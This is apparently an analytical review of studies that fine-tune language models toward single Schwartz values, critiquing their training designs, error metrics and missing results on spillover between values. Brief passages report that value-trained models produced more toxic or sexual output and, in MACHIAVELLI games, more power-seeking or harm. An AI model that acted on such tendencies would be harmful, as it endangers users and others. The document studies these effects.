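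About 79 per cent of the arguments come from an IBM dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote one argument for and one against a controversial topic. Most of the others come from an online consultation on the future of Europe and an Indian website that helps people prepare for debates. A few hundred come from Islamic religious texts, the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and *The New York Times*.

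Three crowdworkers read each argument and marked which of 54 specific values it appeals to, such as "be helpful" or "have a safe country". The 54 values belong to 20 categories that closely resemble Schwartz's 19 refined values. Kang and colleagues use the original ten, so appeals to personal security and to a stable society both count as Security. An argument can have several labels. For example, the one about the Olympic Games is labeled both Benevolence and Universalism.

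Some values appear much more often in the collection than others. "Have a stable society" applies to 18.9 per cent of the arguments, or about 1,760. "Have pleasure", the only specific value in the Hedonism category, applies to 3.3 per cent, or about 310.

The dataset also covers few topics for its size. The 7,368 arguments from IBM share 71 conclusions, an average of more than 100 arguments for each. With so much repetition, a model trained on them may learn opinions about those issues as well as the values behind them.

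### Training on what to say

For the first task, argument generation, the researchers choose a target profile, with a score from 1 to 6 for each of the ten values. For each argument, they find the lowest target score among the values in its labels. If that score is at least 3, the model learns to respond to the conclusion with "I would say", followed by the stance and the premise. If it is below 3, the model learns to begin the response with "I would not say" instead.

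Kang and colleagues use the lowest score because they assume that people rarely make arguments that appeal to a value they care little about. This assumption is debatable, since someone devoted to their friends but indifferent to tradition might still use an argument that appeals to both.

They chose 3 as the threshold because it is the middle of the scale, and acknowledge that another threshold might suit some profiles better. Any threshold reduces each value's score to a yes or a no. One of their profiles has Tradition at 4.2, Stimulation at 3.4, Security at 3.1 and Conformity at 2.9, with the other six values lower. The model therefore learns to make arguments that appeal only to Security and to reject those that appeal only to Conformity, although the two scores differ by 0.2. Raising Tradition from 4.2 to 6 would not change any examples in this task.

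### Training on ratings

The second task, question answering, turns each argument into a first-person statement, and the model chooses how well the statement describes it from the six PVQ answers. The training answer contains a value from the argument's labels, how important that value is, and finally the target score. For Tradition with a target score of 4, the answer is "Because I think tradition is somewhat important to me, my answer is 4."

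Target scores with decimals are rounded up or down at random, and the decimal part is the probability of rounding up. A score of 4.2 becomes 5 in 20 per cent of cases and 4 in the rest, so the ratings preserve differences that the threshold removes. An argument with two labels produces two training examples, one for each value.

The model can therefore do well on this task by recognizing which value a statement expresses and recalling the number that goes with that value. The same ability is enough for the PVQ, which uses portraits instead of arguments. Kang and colleagues even introduced the portraits with the same instruction they had used in training.

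### Benevolence at 6 and everything else at 1

To strengthen only Benevolence with this method, a researcher might give it a target score of 6 and each of the other nine values a target score of 1. The table shows what the model would then learn from five kinds of argument.

| Values in the argument | Lowest target score | Argument task | Rating task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | "I would say" | 6 |
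| Benevolence and Universalism | 1 | "I would not say" | 6 for Benevolence, 1 for Universalism |
| Benevolence and Achievement | 1 | "I would not say" | 6 for Benevolence, 1 for Achievement |
| Universalism | 1 | "I would not say" | 1 |
| Achievement | 1 | "I would not say" | 1 |

The training examples push Universalism down just as strongly as Achievement, even though Universalism is next to Benevolence on Schwartz's circle and Achievement is on the far side.

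Part of the training works against Benevolence. The argument about the Olympic Games appeals to friendship, but the model learns that it would not make this argument, because the argument also appeals to Universalism. In the rating task, the same statement has two correct answers, 6 and 1. The model can learn both because each answer names its value before the number. When the model later rates a new statement that expresses both values, its rating may depend on which value it names.

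A less extreme profile does not solve the problem, because the argument task cannot represent a strong commitment to Benevolence together with a moderate one to the other nine values. If the researcher sets the other nine to 3, every argument passes the threshold and the model learns to answer "I would say" to all of them, whatever the target value is. If the researcher sets them to 2.9, the model learns to reject the same arguments as it would at 1.

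For some targets, the model would see very few arguments that it is supposed to make. With Hedonism at 6 and the other values at 1, at most about 310 of the 9,324 arguments could pass, and any of those with a second label would fail. The model would be trained to reject more than 96 per cent of the arguments, so it could do well on the argument task by rejecting nearly all of them.

### Do arguments alone change questionnaire answers?

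Kang and colleagues trained on averages of people's survey answers instead of profiles like these. They took the PVQ answers of 54,763 people in 28 European countries, sorted the people into 100 groups with similar values, and averaged the scores for each group and each country, which gave them 128 target profiles. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, separately on each profile. To find out what each task contributes, they also trained versions on arguments alone and on ratings alone.

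The researchers gave the trained models four tests. In one, the models wrote arguments for people to judge. The other three were the 40-item PVQ, a set of 500 everyday situations where the model had to say whether it would behave the same way, and European Social Survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy. The table gives the average error on these three. To calculate it, the researchers put the model's results and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared differences, so 0 is a perfect match.

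| Training | PVQ | Everyday behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments alone | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Ratings alone | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.099 |

On the PVQ's 1-to-6 scale, these errors mean that the models typically missed by about 2.1 points after training on arguments alone, 1.2 after training on ratings alone and 0.9 after both. The models trained on arguments alone did about as well as an untrained LLaMA-7B with the target profile in its prompt, whose error was 0.189.

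An error of 0.182 is very large for this kind of profile. On the three target profiles that Kang and colleagues print in full, a respondent who alternated between 3 and 4 regardless of the question would have errors of about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08. Training on arguments alone therefore probably left the models further from their targets than middling answers to every question would have. The full method's average error of 0.034 is close to the lowest of those three errors, so it is less impressive than it looks beside 0.182.

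The results suggest that argument text has little influence on questionnaire answers, but there are other explanations for the gap. The rating task closely resembles the PVQ, whereas the models trained on arguments alone had never practised giving ratings from 1 to 6. Their training data also showed only whether each value was above or below the threshold, which is too little information to reproduce a score such as 4.2. Kang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the argument task allowing only two answers.

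Unfamiliarity with the rating scale cannot fully explain why training on arguments alone was the least effective, because it was also the least effective on the test of everyday behaviour, which asks the model only to agree or disagree. Human judges also compared arguments from the trained models with arguments from a prompted LLaMA-7B, for 40 of the profiles and two topics each. Kang and colleagues concluded that training on arguments was less effective than training on ratings even at making a model's own arguments reflect the target profile.

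Adding arguments to the ratings seemed to reduce the error on the PVQ, which fell from 0.053 to 0.034, but the average error on opinions did not improve. The model trained on both also received more training than the model trained on ratings alone, so a fair comparison would need a model with the same amount of extra training on ratings.

None of these figures shows whether training on arguments changed the scores, because the comparison does not include the PVQ scores of LLaMA-7B before training, without a profile in its prompt. Scores that are far from the target after training could have moved a long way toward it or not changed at all.

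The results also don't isolate the effect of training on one value. Each of the 128 profiles sets scores for all ten values, and the error is an average across them. If a model trained on a group with high Benevolence also scores high on Universalism, it may only be reproducing a pattern in the survey data.

The profiles may be scored in reverse. In all three printed profiles, Benevolence has the lowest score or ties for the lowest, at 1.5 to 2.1, and in two of them Power has the highest. People usually rank Benevolence near the top and Power near the bottom. The European Social Survey records "very much like me" as 1, so Kang and colleagues probably used its numbers without reversing them.

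This wouldn't affect the errors on the PVQ, because the researchers compared the models with the same numbers used to train them. Values that rise and fall together would still do so. But the model for a group that cares a great deal about Benevolence would have been trained to call it unimportant, which would distort the tests on behaviour and opinions.

### The 154 Llama-2 models

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, did train models on profiles with a single high value. They applied the Value Injection Method to Llama-2 7B, the successor of the model that Kang and colleagues used, and trained it separately on 154 profiles:

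- Ten profiles set one value to 6 and the other nine to 1.
- Four profiles set all the values in one higher-order group to 6 and the rest to 1.
- The remaining 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey, ten for each of the 14 artificial profiles.

They chose the real profiles by finding the respondents closest to each artificial profile. They measured closeness with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each value's share of a profile's total. In the artificial Benevolence profile, Benevolence has 6 of the 15 points, or 40 per cent. A person who scores 6 on Benevolence and 4 on each of the other nine values gives it 6 of 42 points, or 14 per cent. Even the closest respondents may therefore have much flatter profiles than the artificial one.

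After training, all 154 models answered the 40-item PVQ. Their average error was 0.0759, which means a typical answer was off by about 1.4 points. Choi and colleagues report only this overall average in the paper and its appendices. They don't break down the ten single-value models' PVQ scores by value, so no published result shows how training a model on Benevolence affected its Universalism score.

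The average error does not show that the target values rose, because a model can get a low error on a single-value profile mainly by learning to reject everything. A model that answers 1 to every question matches nine of the ten scores in such a profile exactly and misses the target by the full length of the scale. Its error is 0.1, not much worse than the reported average.

Even if Choi and colleagues published the missing scores, simply comparing each score before and after training couldn't reveal spillover, because both the artificial and the real profiles specify a level for every untargeted value.

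The distances between the scores and their prescribed levels would be more informative. In the ten single-value models, the prescribed level is 1 for all 90 untargeted scores. If the scores for values near the targeted one on Schwartz's circle stayed well above 1 while those for opposing values came close to it, training would have fallen short in the way that the circle predicts.

Even this pattern could have another explanation. A model trained on ratings has learned to name a value before it gives a number, and it may name the wrong one. Suppose the Benevolence model mistakes one in four Universalism portraits for Benevolence and answers 6, and correctly answers 1 to the others. Its Universalism score would be 2.25. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models confuse neighbouring values far more often than opposing ones, so these errors would keep the neighbours' scores high even if the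 values themselves were unconnected. Researchers could check for this by recording which value the model names for each portrait.

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on four datasets unrelated to values: two of general instructions, one of grammar corrections and one of dialogue summaries. Their study was about safety, and they compared these models with the value-trained ones only on toxic and biased output. Comparing value scores as well would have helped show how much fine-tuning itself changes them. The study's main finding was that particular values were associated with particular kinds of harmful output, such as Hedonism with sexual content.

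The paper shows that models can learn more from arguments than the labels describe. Choi and colleagues noticed that arguments labelled Power are often about the need to prevent violence. Those labelled Stimulation included a debate about whether police may lure suspects into committing crimes, in which both sides were strict toward offenders. The researchers use these features to explain why models trained toward Power or Stimulation were less likely to help with some harmful requests. Similarly, a model trained on the Power arguments might score higher on Security in the PVQ because of their subject matter.

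### Leaving the other nine values free

No published study appears to have trained a model on arguments for one Schwartz value without also specifying the other nine. The code that Kang and colleagues released trains and tests only the 128 survey profiles. Nie and colleagues trained on one value at a time, but used survey-style statements instead of arguments.

The closest study is by Arora and colleagues, on 15 traits of AI replies. From four existing collections of paired replies, they kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed the target trait. If that reply was marked as worse, they swapped the labels to mark it as better. The training therefore always rewarded the target trait. It set no level for the other traits, though the two replies in a pair could still differ in them.

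The researchers then asked the trained models to write 6,360 texts, including essays, about 212 political issues, so this test is closer to argument writing than a questionnaire is. Related traits became more common in the texts, and sometimes contrasting ones did too. This is evidence that training on one trait can change others. The experiment doesn't test Schwartz's circle, because the 15 traits are not his values and have no established order.

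The Touché23-ValueEval arguments would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train one model to make the arguments labeled only with Benevolence, leaving out the rejected arguments and the ratings. The researcher could then train a second model on arguments for the same stances on the same topics, but with labels from all the other values in equal numbers. If Universalism rose more in the Benevolence model, the topics and stances could not easily explain the difference.

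Such a test would be harder for rare values. Hedonism has at most about 310 arguments, and fewer after removing those with a second label. The labels are also imperfect, because crowdworkers may have missed an appeal to Universalism in an argument they marked only as Benevolence. The researcher would need to have the selected arguments relabelled, with particular attention to neighbouring values, before treating a rise in one of those values as spillover.

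## What happens after training on survey answers about one value?

Fine-tuning on survey answers can sharply lower a model's rating of the target value while changing its ratings of the other nine much less. When Nie and colleagues trained three models this way, ratings of the target fell by more than two points on a scale from 1 to 6. But they trained the models to keep rating the other nine as before, so the result doesn't show that the ten values are independent. It's also unclear from the published figures whether those nine ratings rose or fell.

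### One value lowered, nine held in place

Nie and colleagues started with 594 first-person statements about the ten values. In one Achievement statement, for example, the speaker sets high goals and works hard to reach them. They combined each statement with differently worded survey questions to make about 16,000 training examples. One question asks how much the statement motivates the model's actions, from 1 ("hardly ever") to 6 ("consistently").

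The researchers used the original model's most frequent rating of each statement as the baseline answer for every wording of that statement. To lower Achievement, they changed the answer to 1 for every Achievement statement and kept the baseline answers for all the others. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the whole set, and repeated this for each of the ten values.

If the values have equal shares of the data, about 1,600 examples teach the model to answer 1 and about 14,400 teach it to repeat its usual rating. The larger group strongly discourages spillover to the other nine values. By contrast, the rating task in the Value Injection Method moves all ten values to chosen levels.

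The control adapter learned from the same questions with every answer left at the baseline.

The study's first version, from August 2025, had a different title and divided the values into 20 narrower ones. The results below come from the current version, which uses ten values, except where the earlier version helps explain them.

### Ratings of new statements

Nie and colleagues tested the adapters on statements they had left out of the training data. The table gives the averages over the ten adapters for each model.

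| Model | Fall in the target | Absolute change in the other nine | Change as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 14% |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 0.18 | 7% |

The cosine formula for Schwartz's circle predicts that the other nine values will move, up or down, by an average of 61 per cent as much as the target. They moved far less in all three models, so training can largely suppress any connections between values, at least on survey questions.

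The adapters differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen can apparently learn to rate Power low with almost no change to its other answers, since that training changed its ratings of the other values by only 0.05 on average. If each value had about the same number of test statements, none of those other values moved by as much as half a point.

LLaMA's ratings of the other nine values were much harder to keep stable. They changed by 0.89 on average when the target was Security and by 0.75 when it was Benevolence. These cases are the most interesting for the value circle because the ratings changed even though the training data worked against it.

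The direction of the changes is missing. They would average 0.89 in size if Conformity and Power, the neighbours of Security, each fell by two points, Self-direction and Stimulation each rose by two, and the other five values stayed the same. That pattern would strongly support the circle. But the average would also be 0.89 if all nine values fell by that amount because the model had learned to give lower ratings in general.

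Nie and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendix, whether training on one value raised or lowered each of the others. A table of these changes would need only 90 entries per model, nine for each of the ten trained values, and the ratings needed to fill it already exist. Nie and colleagues promise to release their code and data, which would let other researchers produce the table by training the adapters again. Because the ratings are raw, the table would also avoid the artificial shifts that centring introduces.

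### The Hedonism adapter

In Falcon, training against Hedonism had no effect on the ratings it was supposed to lower. The average fall was 0.00.

Falcon probably had room to rate Hedonism below its starting point, so a starting rating of 1, the minimum, is unlikely to explain this result. In the first version of the study, Falcon's Hedonism ratings fell by 1.78 points, which means they started at an average of 2.78 or higher.

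A more likely explanation is that the test was too small. It contained only 54 Hedonism examples, which at about 27 wordings per statement could come from as few as two statements. If Falcon happened to treat both as being about something else, the result would be zero.

The Reddit test described below also suggests that the adapter had an effect. On 20 posts about Hedonism, Falcon's judgments moved 16 points in the expected direction on the stricter of the study's two measures. This sample is also small, but the shift was statistically significant.

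### How much of the change is noise?

Falcon's Hedonism ratings didn't change, but its ratings of the other nine values still changed by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.31 across all ten adapters. So much of the change in Falcon's untargeted values may be unrelated to how far the targeted value's ratings fell.

This 0.24 is only a rough estimate of the noise, because training the Hedonism adapter may have changed other answers. The estimate also doesn't apply to the other models, because Qwen's overall average is already lower, at 0.18.

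Nie and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and report the standard deviation, which measures how much the average varies between runs. But an average can be stable even when it reflects only noise. Suppose a model answers 4 or 5 to every question with equal probability, both before and after training. Its two answers to the same question will differ by one point half the time, so the average absolute change will be close to 0.5 in every run. The standard deviation will be tiny even though the model hasn't changed.

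The measured change also depends on what the new ratings are compared with, which the paper doesn't specify for the survey test. For the Reddit posts and the games, the comparison is with the control. If the survey test used the original model instead, the training procedure itself would produce some change. For example, if the original model rates a Benevolence statement 5 in 16 wordings and 4 in the other 11, the baseline is 5, and training teaches the model to answer 5 every time. For this statement, which the researchers held at its baseline, the average change would be 0.41 compared with the original answers but zero compared with the control, which learned the same thing.

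Such differences between wordings are common. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models questions from the World Values Survey and varied only the prompt style, the order of the options, or the option labels. The answers varied considerably with all three methods the researchers used to read them.

Running the control twice on the same questions and averaging the absolute change between the two runs would give a better estimate of the noise. Any change above that average would be an effect of lowering the target.

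### Learning to recognize a value

A lower rating for Security may mean only that the model has learned to spot statements about Security and answer 1. The test statements were new, but they were written the same way as the training statements and usually made it obvious which value they were about.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, provide evidence that models rely on cues about which value an item measures. Eight open models answered PVQ items about the same value less consistently after the researchers reworded the items to make the values harder to recognize.

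They also compared each model's questionnaire profile with a profile based on its likely replies to users. They took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five ready-made replies that human raters had linked to particular values, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each reply. The ten values ranked quite differently in the two profiles, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the PVQ.

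This isn't simply because the replies measure something unrelated to the questionnaire, since people's PVQ answers did predict which replies they identified with. Shen and colleagues found a similarly weak link between models' survey answers and their ratings of what someone should do in an everyday situation.

Neither study trained models on a value, so neither shows what happens after fine-tuning. But both give a good reason not to treat a 2.5-point fall on a survey as an equally large change in the model's behaviour. Nie and colleagues tested behaviour separately.

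### Judging disputes on Reddit

The main test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. Someone who cares a lot about Security would probably side with the writer, while someone who cares little about it would be more likely to blame them.

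GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most central to the conflict and with the verdicts that a person high or low on that value would give. Two people rated how reasonable these labels were for 290 of the posts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.10 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the choice of verdicts.

The trained model then chose between three verdicts: at fault, not at fault, or neutral. Nie and colleagues compared the probability it gave each verdict with the probability the control gave. Their measure adds the increase for the verdict expected of someone low on the value, the decrease for the opposite verdict, and half the increase, if there is one, for the third. If ten percentage points move from "not at fault" to "at fault" in the loan example, the gain is 20, and if they move to "neutral" instead, the gain is 15.

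| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

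The table leaves out Stimulation, Hedonism and Tradition, which had between 13 and 31 posts each. All the positive results are statistically significant except Qwen's for Power.

Training only on numbers between 1 and 6 changed how the models judged long posts about other people's lives. This change is more convincing than the survey results because the posts don't look like the training data. The change is also hard to attribute to the survey format, since the control had the same format.

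Qwen's lead over LLaMA comes entirely from Security. Without that value, the averages would be 9.5 for Qwen and 10.2 for LLaMA.

Nie and colleagues also tried DPO and activation steering on the same statements. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. Neither method produced an average gain above 1.2 points in any model, and DPO moved LLaMA's judgments 3.6 points in the wrong direction.

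Each adapter's published Reddit results cover only posts about its own target value, so we know little about its effect on the other nine. For example, we don't know whether the Security adapter also changed judgments about Conformity or Benevolence. We can't tell from the posts about Security either, because they involve several values at once. In the loan example, a model would become more likely to blame the writer if it gave less weight to Security or more weight to Benevolence.

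An adapter might also simply make a model more inclined to blame people in general. This would count as a gain for any value where "at fault" is usually the verdict expected of someone low on that value. Testing every adapter on every group of posts would reveal this bias and directly test for spillover in behaviour.

### The failure of Conformity

Conformity was the only value for which all three models' judgments moved in the wrong direction, even though training had lowered its survey ratings. The shifts were small, and the direction of Falcon's depends on how the third verdict is counted. If an increase in that verdict is not counted, Falcon's result changes from −3.6 to +1.7, while LLaMA's and Qwen's remain slightly negative.

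In the first version of the study, Nie and colleagues traced the problem to a mismatch in subject matter. Their statements about conforming in personal relationships were mostly about manners, such as saying please and thank you or smiling at strangers. The Reddit posts that GPT-4o had labeled with this value were about friendships breaking down and people struggling to set boundaries. A model could learn to rate manners as less important without changing how it judges those conflicts.

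The current version adds an explanation based on wording. Many Conformity statements describe restraint or deference, such as following rules, accepting expectations and avoiding offence. Statements about Achievement or Self-direction more often describe things a person sets out to do. Judging a dispute means evaluating what someone did, so training on statements about actions may transfer more easily.

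To test this, Nie and colleagues had a language model rewrite statements about restraint as statements about action, and told it to keep the value and everyday meaning the same. To give an invented example, "I accept the rules of my workplace" might become "I organize my work so that I meet every rule we have agreed on." They also had it rewrite active statements in the opposite way, so "I help my neighbours" might become "Helping neighbours is important to me."

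Training on the action-oriented Conformity statements moved the judgments in the expected direction, which the earlier attempt had failed to do. Both attempts targeted the same value, so whether training on a value affects behaviour can depend on how the statements are phrased. One failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that training on that value cannot change a model's behaviour.

Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The researchers' list of words that signal restraint includes "safe", "stable", "protect" and "cautious", which are hard to avoid in statements about Security. Yet Security produced gains above 10 in every model, including the largest in the study.

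The rewriting may also have changed which values the statements express. A person who organizes, builds and contributes sounds more capable and ambitious than one who accepts and defers, so the new Conformity statements could also express some Achievement. The instructions forbade turning a statement into a different value, but language models often confuse neighbouring values such as Conformity and Security. If the rewritten statements express a second value, setting their ratings to 1 lowers that value too, which could explain part of the improvement on Reddit. People could check this by labelling the statements from before and after the rewriting without knowing the intended value.

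### Raising a value

Nie and colleagues also trained adapters to rate the target value higher. On average, the judgments moved in the intended direction, by 0.6 points in Falcon, 3.6 in LLaMA and 2.1 in Qwen. These shifts were much smaller than those from training adapters to rate the value lower, which were 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 points respectively.

The most likely reason is that the models already rated many of the statements highly. If a statement's baseline rating is 6, training to raise it changes nothing, and the adapter learns the same answer as the control. If the baseline is 5, raising the rating changes it by one point, while lowering it to 1 changes it by four.

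In the first version of the study, for example, Qwen's ratings of statements about a safe and stable society, which measure Security, fell by 3.93 points. Ratings can't go below 1, so these must have averaged at least 4.93 before training and could have risen by about one point at most. Lowering Security moved Qwen's judgments by 60.7 points, while raising it moved them by only 2.5 points, and in the wrong direction.

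A lack of room can explain a small effect but not one with the wrong sign. Raising Security also backfired in Falcon, by 2.1 points, and raising Universalism did so in Qwen, by 2.5. In these three cases, the judgments shifted toward the verdict expected of someone low on the value whether training lowered the value or raised it. Some of the shift may therefore come from a general change in how the model assigns blame. If that change is about as large when training lowers a value as when it raises one, it can't be a large part of Qwen's 60.7 points, but the two kinds of training may have different side effects.

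Self-direction in Qwen is an exception to the overall pattern. Raising it moved the judgments 11.9 points in the intended direction, more than the 8.7 points from lowering it.

The cosine formula for Schwartz's circle treats raising and lowering a value as having equal and opposite effects, but a model that already endorses almost everything can be pushed much further down than up. The held-out survey results all come from lowering a value, so reversing their signs would not reliably predict the effects of training a model to care more about Benevolence.

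### Text-based games

The last test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games. At each step the model picks one of several actions. It earns points for completing goals, and the benchmark records how often it seeks power, causes harm or breaks moral rules.

Lowering Achievement had the clearest effect, as one might expect in games that reward pursuing goals. Lowering Power had mixed effects. Nie and colleagues treat the games as a secondary test because most Schwartz values don't obviously correspond to anything the benchmark records.

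The first version of the study ran the games with profiles that changed several values at once. In Qwen, a profile intended to minimize power-seeking cut it by about 20 per cent and cut harm to other characters by almost half. Falcon hardly changed under any profile. In LLaMA, a profile intended to maximize the score led to more power-seeking and moral violations, but the average score fell from 114 to 107, which is within the normal variation between runs. These results can't be traced to any one value because several changed together.

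## What happens after training on invented scenarios that express one value?

Chen and Shen trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on invented situations about one value at a time and scored all ten values before and after. The training data didn't specify levels for the other nine, which makes this the closest published experiment to a direct test of Schwartz's circle. But the target values moved only slightly, and Security fell when training was supposed to raise it. Chen and Shen also don't publish how far each untargeted value rose or fell, so nobody can yet compare those changes with the circle.

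### 264 scenes and 29,568 actions

Chen and Shen had GPT-4o-mini write 264 scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. In one American scene, a stay-at-home father makes pancakes while his wife hurries to get ready for work and their children play on the floor.

Each of the 264 scenes comes with two actions for each of 56 narrower values, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it, which makes 29,568 records. Schwartz's theory groups the narrower values into the ten broad ones. Wealth and authority belong to Power, for example. Benevolence and Universalism have nine narrower values each, while Hedonism has only two, pleasure and enjoying life.

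In the breakfast scene, the action that expresses Hedonism is to pour plenty of maple syrup over the pancakes and savour it. The action against Hedonism is to make pancakes for the children and go without a much-wanted cup of coffee.

Chen and Shen kept about 80 of the scenes for testing and trained on the rest. They paid 27 people to check 54 of the records. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 4.20 for how well an action matched its intended value, but only 2.97 for how well the scene avoided hinting at a right answer.

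### Scoring a value from agreement with actions

The model rates each action from 1 to 5. Chen and Shen convert the ratings to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and reverse the sign if the action goes against the value. Suppose the model gives both breakfast actions a 4. For Hedonism, the syrup scores 0.5 and the missed coffee scores −0.5, so the average is 0. If the model later gives the syrup a 2 and the missed coffee a 5, the scores are −0.5 and −1, and the average is −0.75. A value's overall score is the average of such numbers across its narrower values and the test scenes.

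This has an advantage over the Portrait Values Questionnaire when a model simply becomes more agreeable. Such a model rates both kinds of action higher, and the effects roughly cancel, whereas all ten raw scores on the questionnaire would rise.

The change in the target value is the gain:

gain = target's score after training − target's score before training

For every other value, Chen and Shen calculate the change per unit of gain:

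relative shift = average change in the other value / |gain|

If Security rises by 0.40 and Tradition rises by 0.10, Tradition's relative shift is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The vertical bars remove the sign of the target's gain, so the result has the same sign as the other value's change. Tradition would therefore also score 0.25 if it rose by 0.10 while Security fell by 0.40, which is the opposite of what the circle predicts for two values on the same side. Anyone testing the circle also needs to know whether the target rose or fell.

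### What the training data contained

Chen and Shen divided the training records by value and used only the target value's records in each run. There are 2,646 for Security, 1,874 for Power, 1,118 for Stimulation and 748 for Hedonism. No record trains the model to rate an action about any other value, so the design does not constrain the other nine.

The text of an action, however, can express more than its intended value. In the breakfast example, the action against Hedonism is also a small sacrifice for the children, and its wording mentions their happiness. Training a model to favour such actions teaches it Benevolence as well as less Hedonism. If its Benevolence score then rises, as the circle weakly predicts, the cause may be the content of these actions rather than the reduction in Hedonism. The human raters judged whether an action fitted its intended value but did not record which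 other values it expressed, so the extent of this problem is unknown.

It is also unclear what the model learned to produce, because the paper includes no complete training example and the records would suit at least two tasks: writing an action that fits the value, or deciding whether to take a given action. In the test, the model rates actions. If it was trained to write them, some of the weak results below could mean that this skill did not carry over to rating.

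### How far the targets moved

For each target, Chen and Shen trained one LoRA adapter with SFT and another with DPO, and tested the model at up to six checkpoints during training. The table gives averages over those checkpoints. Chen and Shen describe negative gains as failures, so a positive gain apparently means a change in the intended direction, even for a value that training was meant to lower. The coupling score, explained below, measures how closely the changes in the ten values are connected.

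| Target | Gain, SFT | Gain, DPO | Coupling, SFT | Coupling, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, raised | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
| Power, lowered | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Stimulation, lowered | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Hedonism, lowered | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |

The Hedonism averages rest on less data, with one usable checkpoint for SFT and four for DPO.

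One step on the five-point rating scale equals 0.5, so even the largest gain, for Stimulation, is only half a step. All other changes are less than a third of a step. According to the text, SFT achieves higher gains than DPO with modestly worse coupling, but the table supports this only for Stimulation. DPO did better on Power and Hedonism, and both methods failed on Security.

Security did have room to rise, since prompting the same model raised it by 0.12 to 0.16.

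If a positive gain does mean a fall for the values that training was meant to lower, then the scores for the four target values fell in seven of the eight cases, including those where training was meant to raise them. The exception is Power under SFT, which hardly changed. A general effect of fine-tuning could produce this pattern. If the original model scores above zero on most values, and training makes its ratings a little more random or more neutral, every score would drift toward zero. This would look like success for Stimulation, which training was meant to lower, and like failure for Security, which it was meant to raise.

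Chen and Shen don't report the starting scores or train a control on unrelated text, so this explanation remains a guess. The changes in the other nine values would help test it. If all nine had fallen too, the gain for Stimulation would be weak evidence that the training affected Stimulation in particular.

The gains may also differ from one run to the next. In a separate check, Chen and Shen repeated DPO with three other settings of β, the constant in the DPO formula. The average gain was about 0.015 each time, and every checkpoint stayed between −0.01 and 0.06. They don't name the target in this check, but all four DPO averages in the table are outside that range.

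### The missing signs

Chen and Shen could have used the formula for relative shift to report nine signed numbers for each target, but they publish none for SFT or DPO in the main text or the appendix. Readers therefore can't tell which untargeted values rose and which fell. Nie and colleagues also don't report these changes for models trained on survey answers.

For Stimulation, the numbers for the other values would be worth having because SFT moved it the most. The circle predicts that Self-direction and Hedonism would fall with it, while Conformity, Security and Tradition would rise. The failed Security runs would be just as informative. Security fell, so the circle's predictions for a drop in Security apply, whatever the researchers intended.

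### Shifts that go together

Instead of average changes, Chen and Shen concentrate on whether two values change in the same scenes. For each pair of values, they correlate the changes across samples:

R(u, w) = rank correlation between the changes in u and the changes in w

A rank correlation uses only the order of the numbers. It is 1 if ranking the scenes by how much Tradition rose gives the same order as ranking them by how much Conformity rose, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

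This is a different question from whether a value rises or falls on average, and the two can have opposite answers. In the invented example below, training lowers Power.

| Scene | Change in Power | Change in Universalism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Average | −0.35 | +0.25 |

Power falls and Universalism rises in every scene, as the circle predicts for opposing values. Yet the correlation between their changes is +1, because Universalism rises most where Power falls least. Someone who saw only the correlation would conclude that the two values move in the same direction. Similarly, two values that both fall in every scene can have a negative correlation. Correlations can show that changes in two values are connected, but testing what happens to an opposing value requires the average shifts.

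### A formula that doesn't fit its results

Chen and Shen combine the correlations into a score for each value, which they call its Value Alignment Tax, and a score for the whole system, called the coupling score here:

score for value u = √( sum of R(u, w)² over all w )

coupling score = √( sum of R(u, w)² over all pairs ) / √10

The printed formula can't produce the reported results. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal of the ten-by-ten correlation table contains ten ones. Even if all ten values changed independently, the sum would be at least 10, and the coupling score would be √10 / √10 = 1. The reported scores are all between about 0.09 and 0.16.

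The calculation must therefore leave out the diagonal, as the heatmaps in the appendix do. That leaves 90 correlations, with each pair of values counted twice. If they all have the same size r, the formula gives √(90r²) / √10 = 3r, so a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.04.

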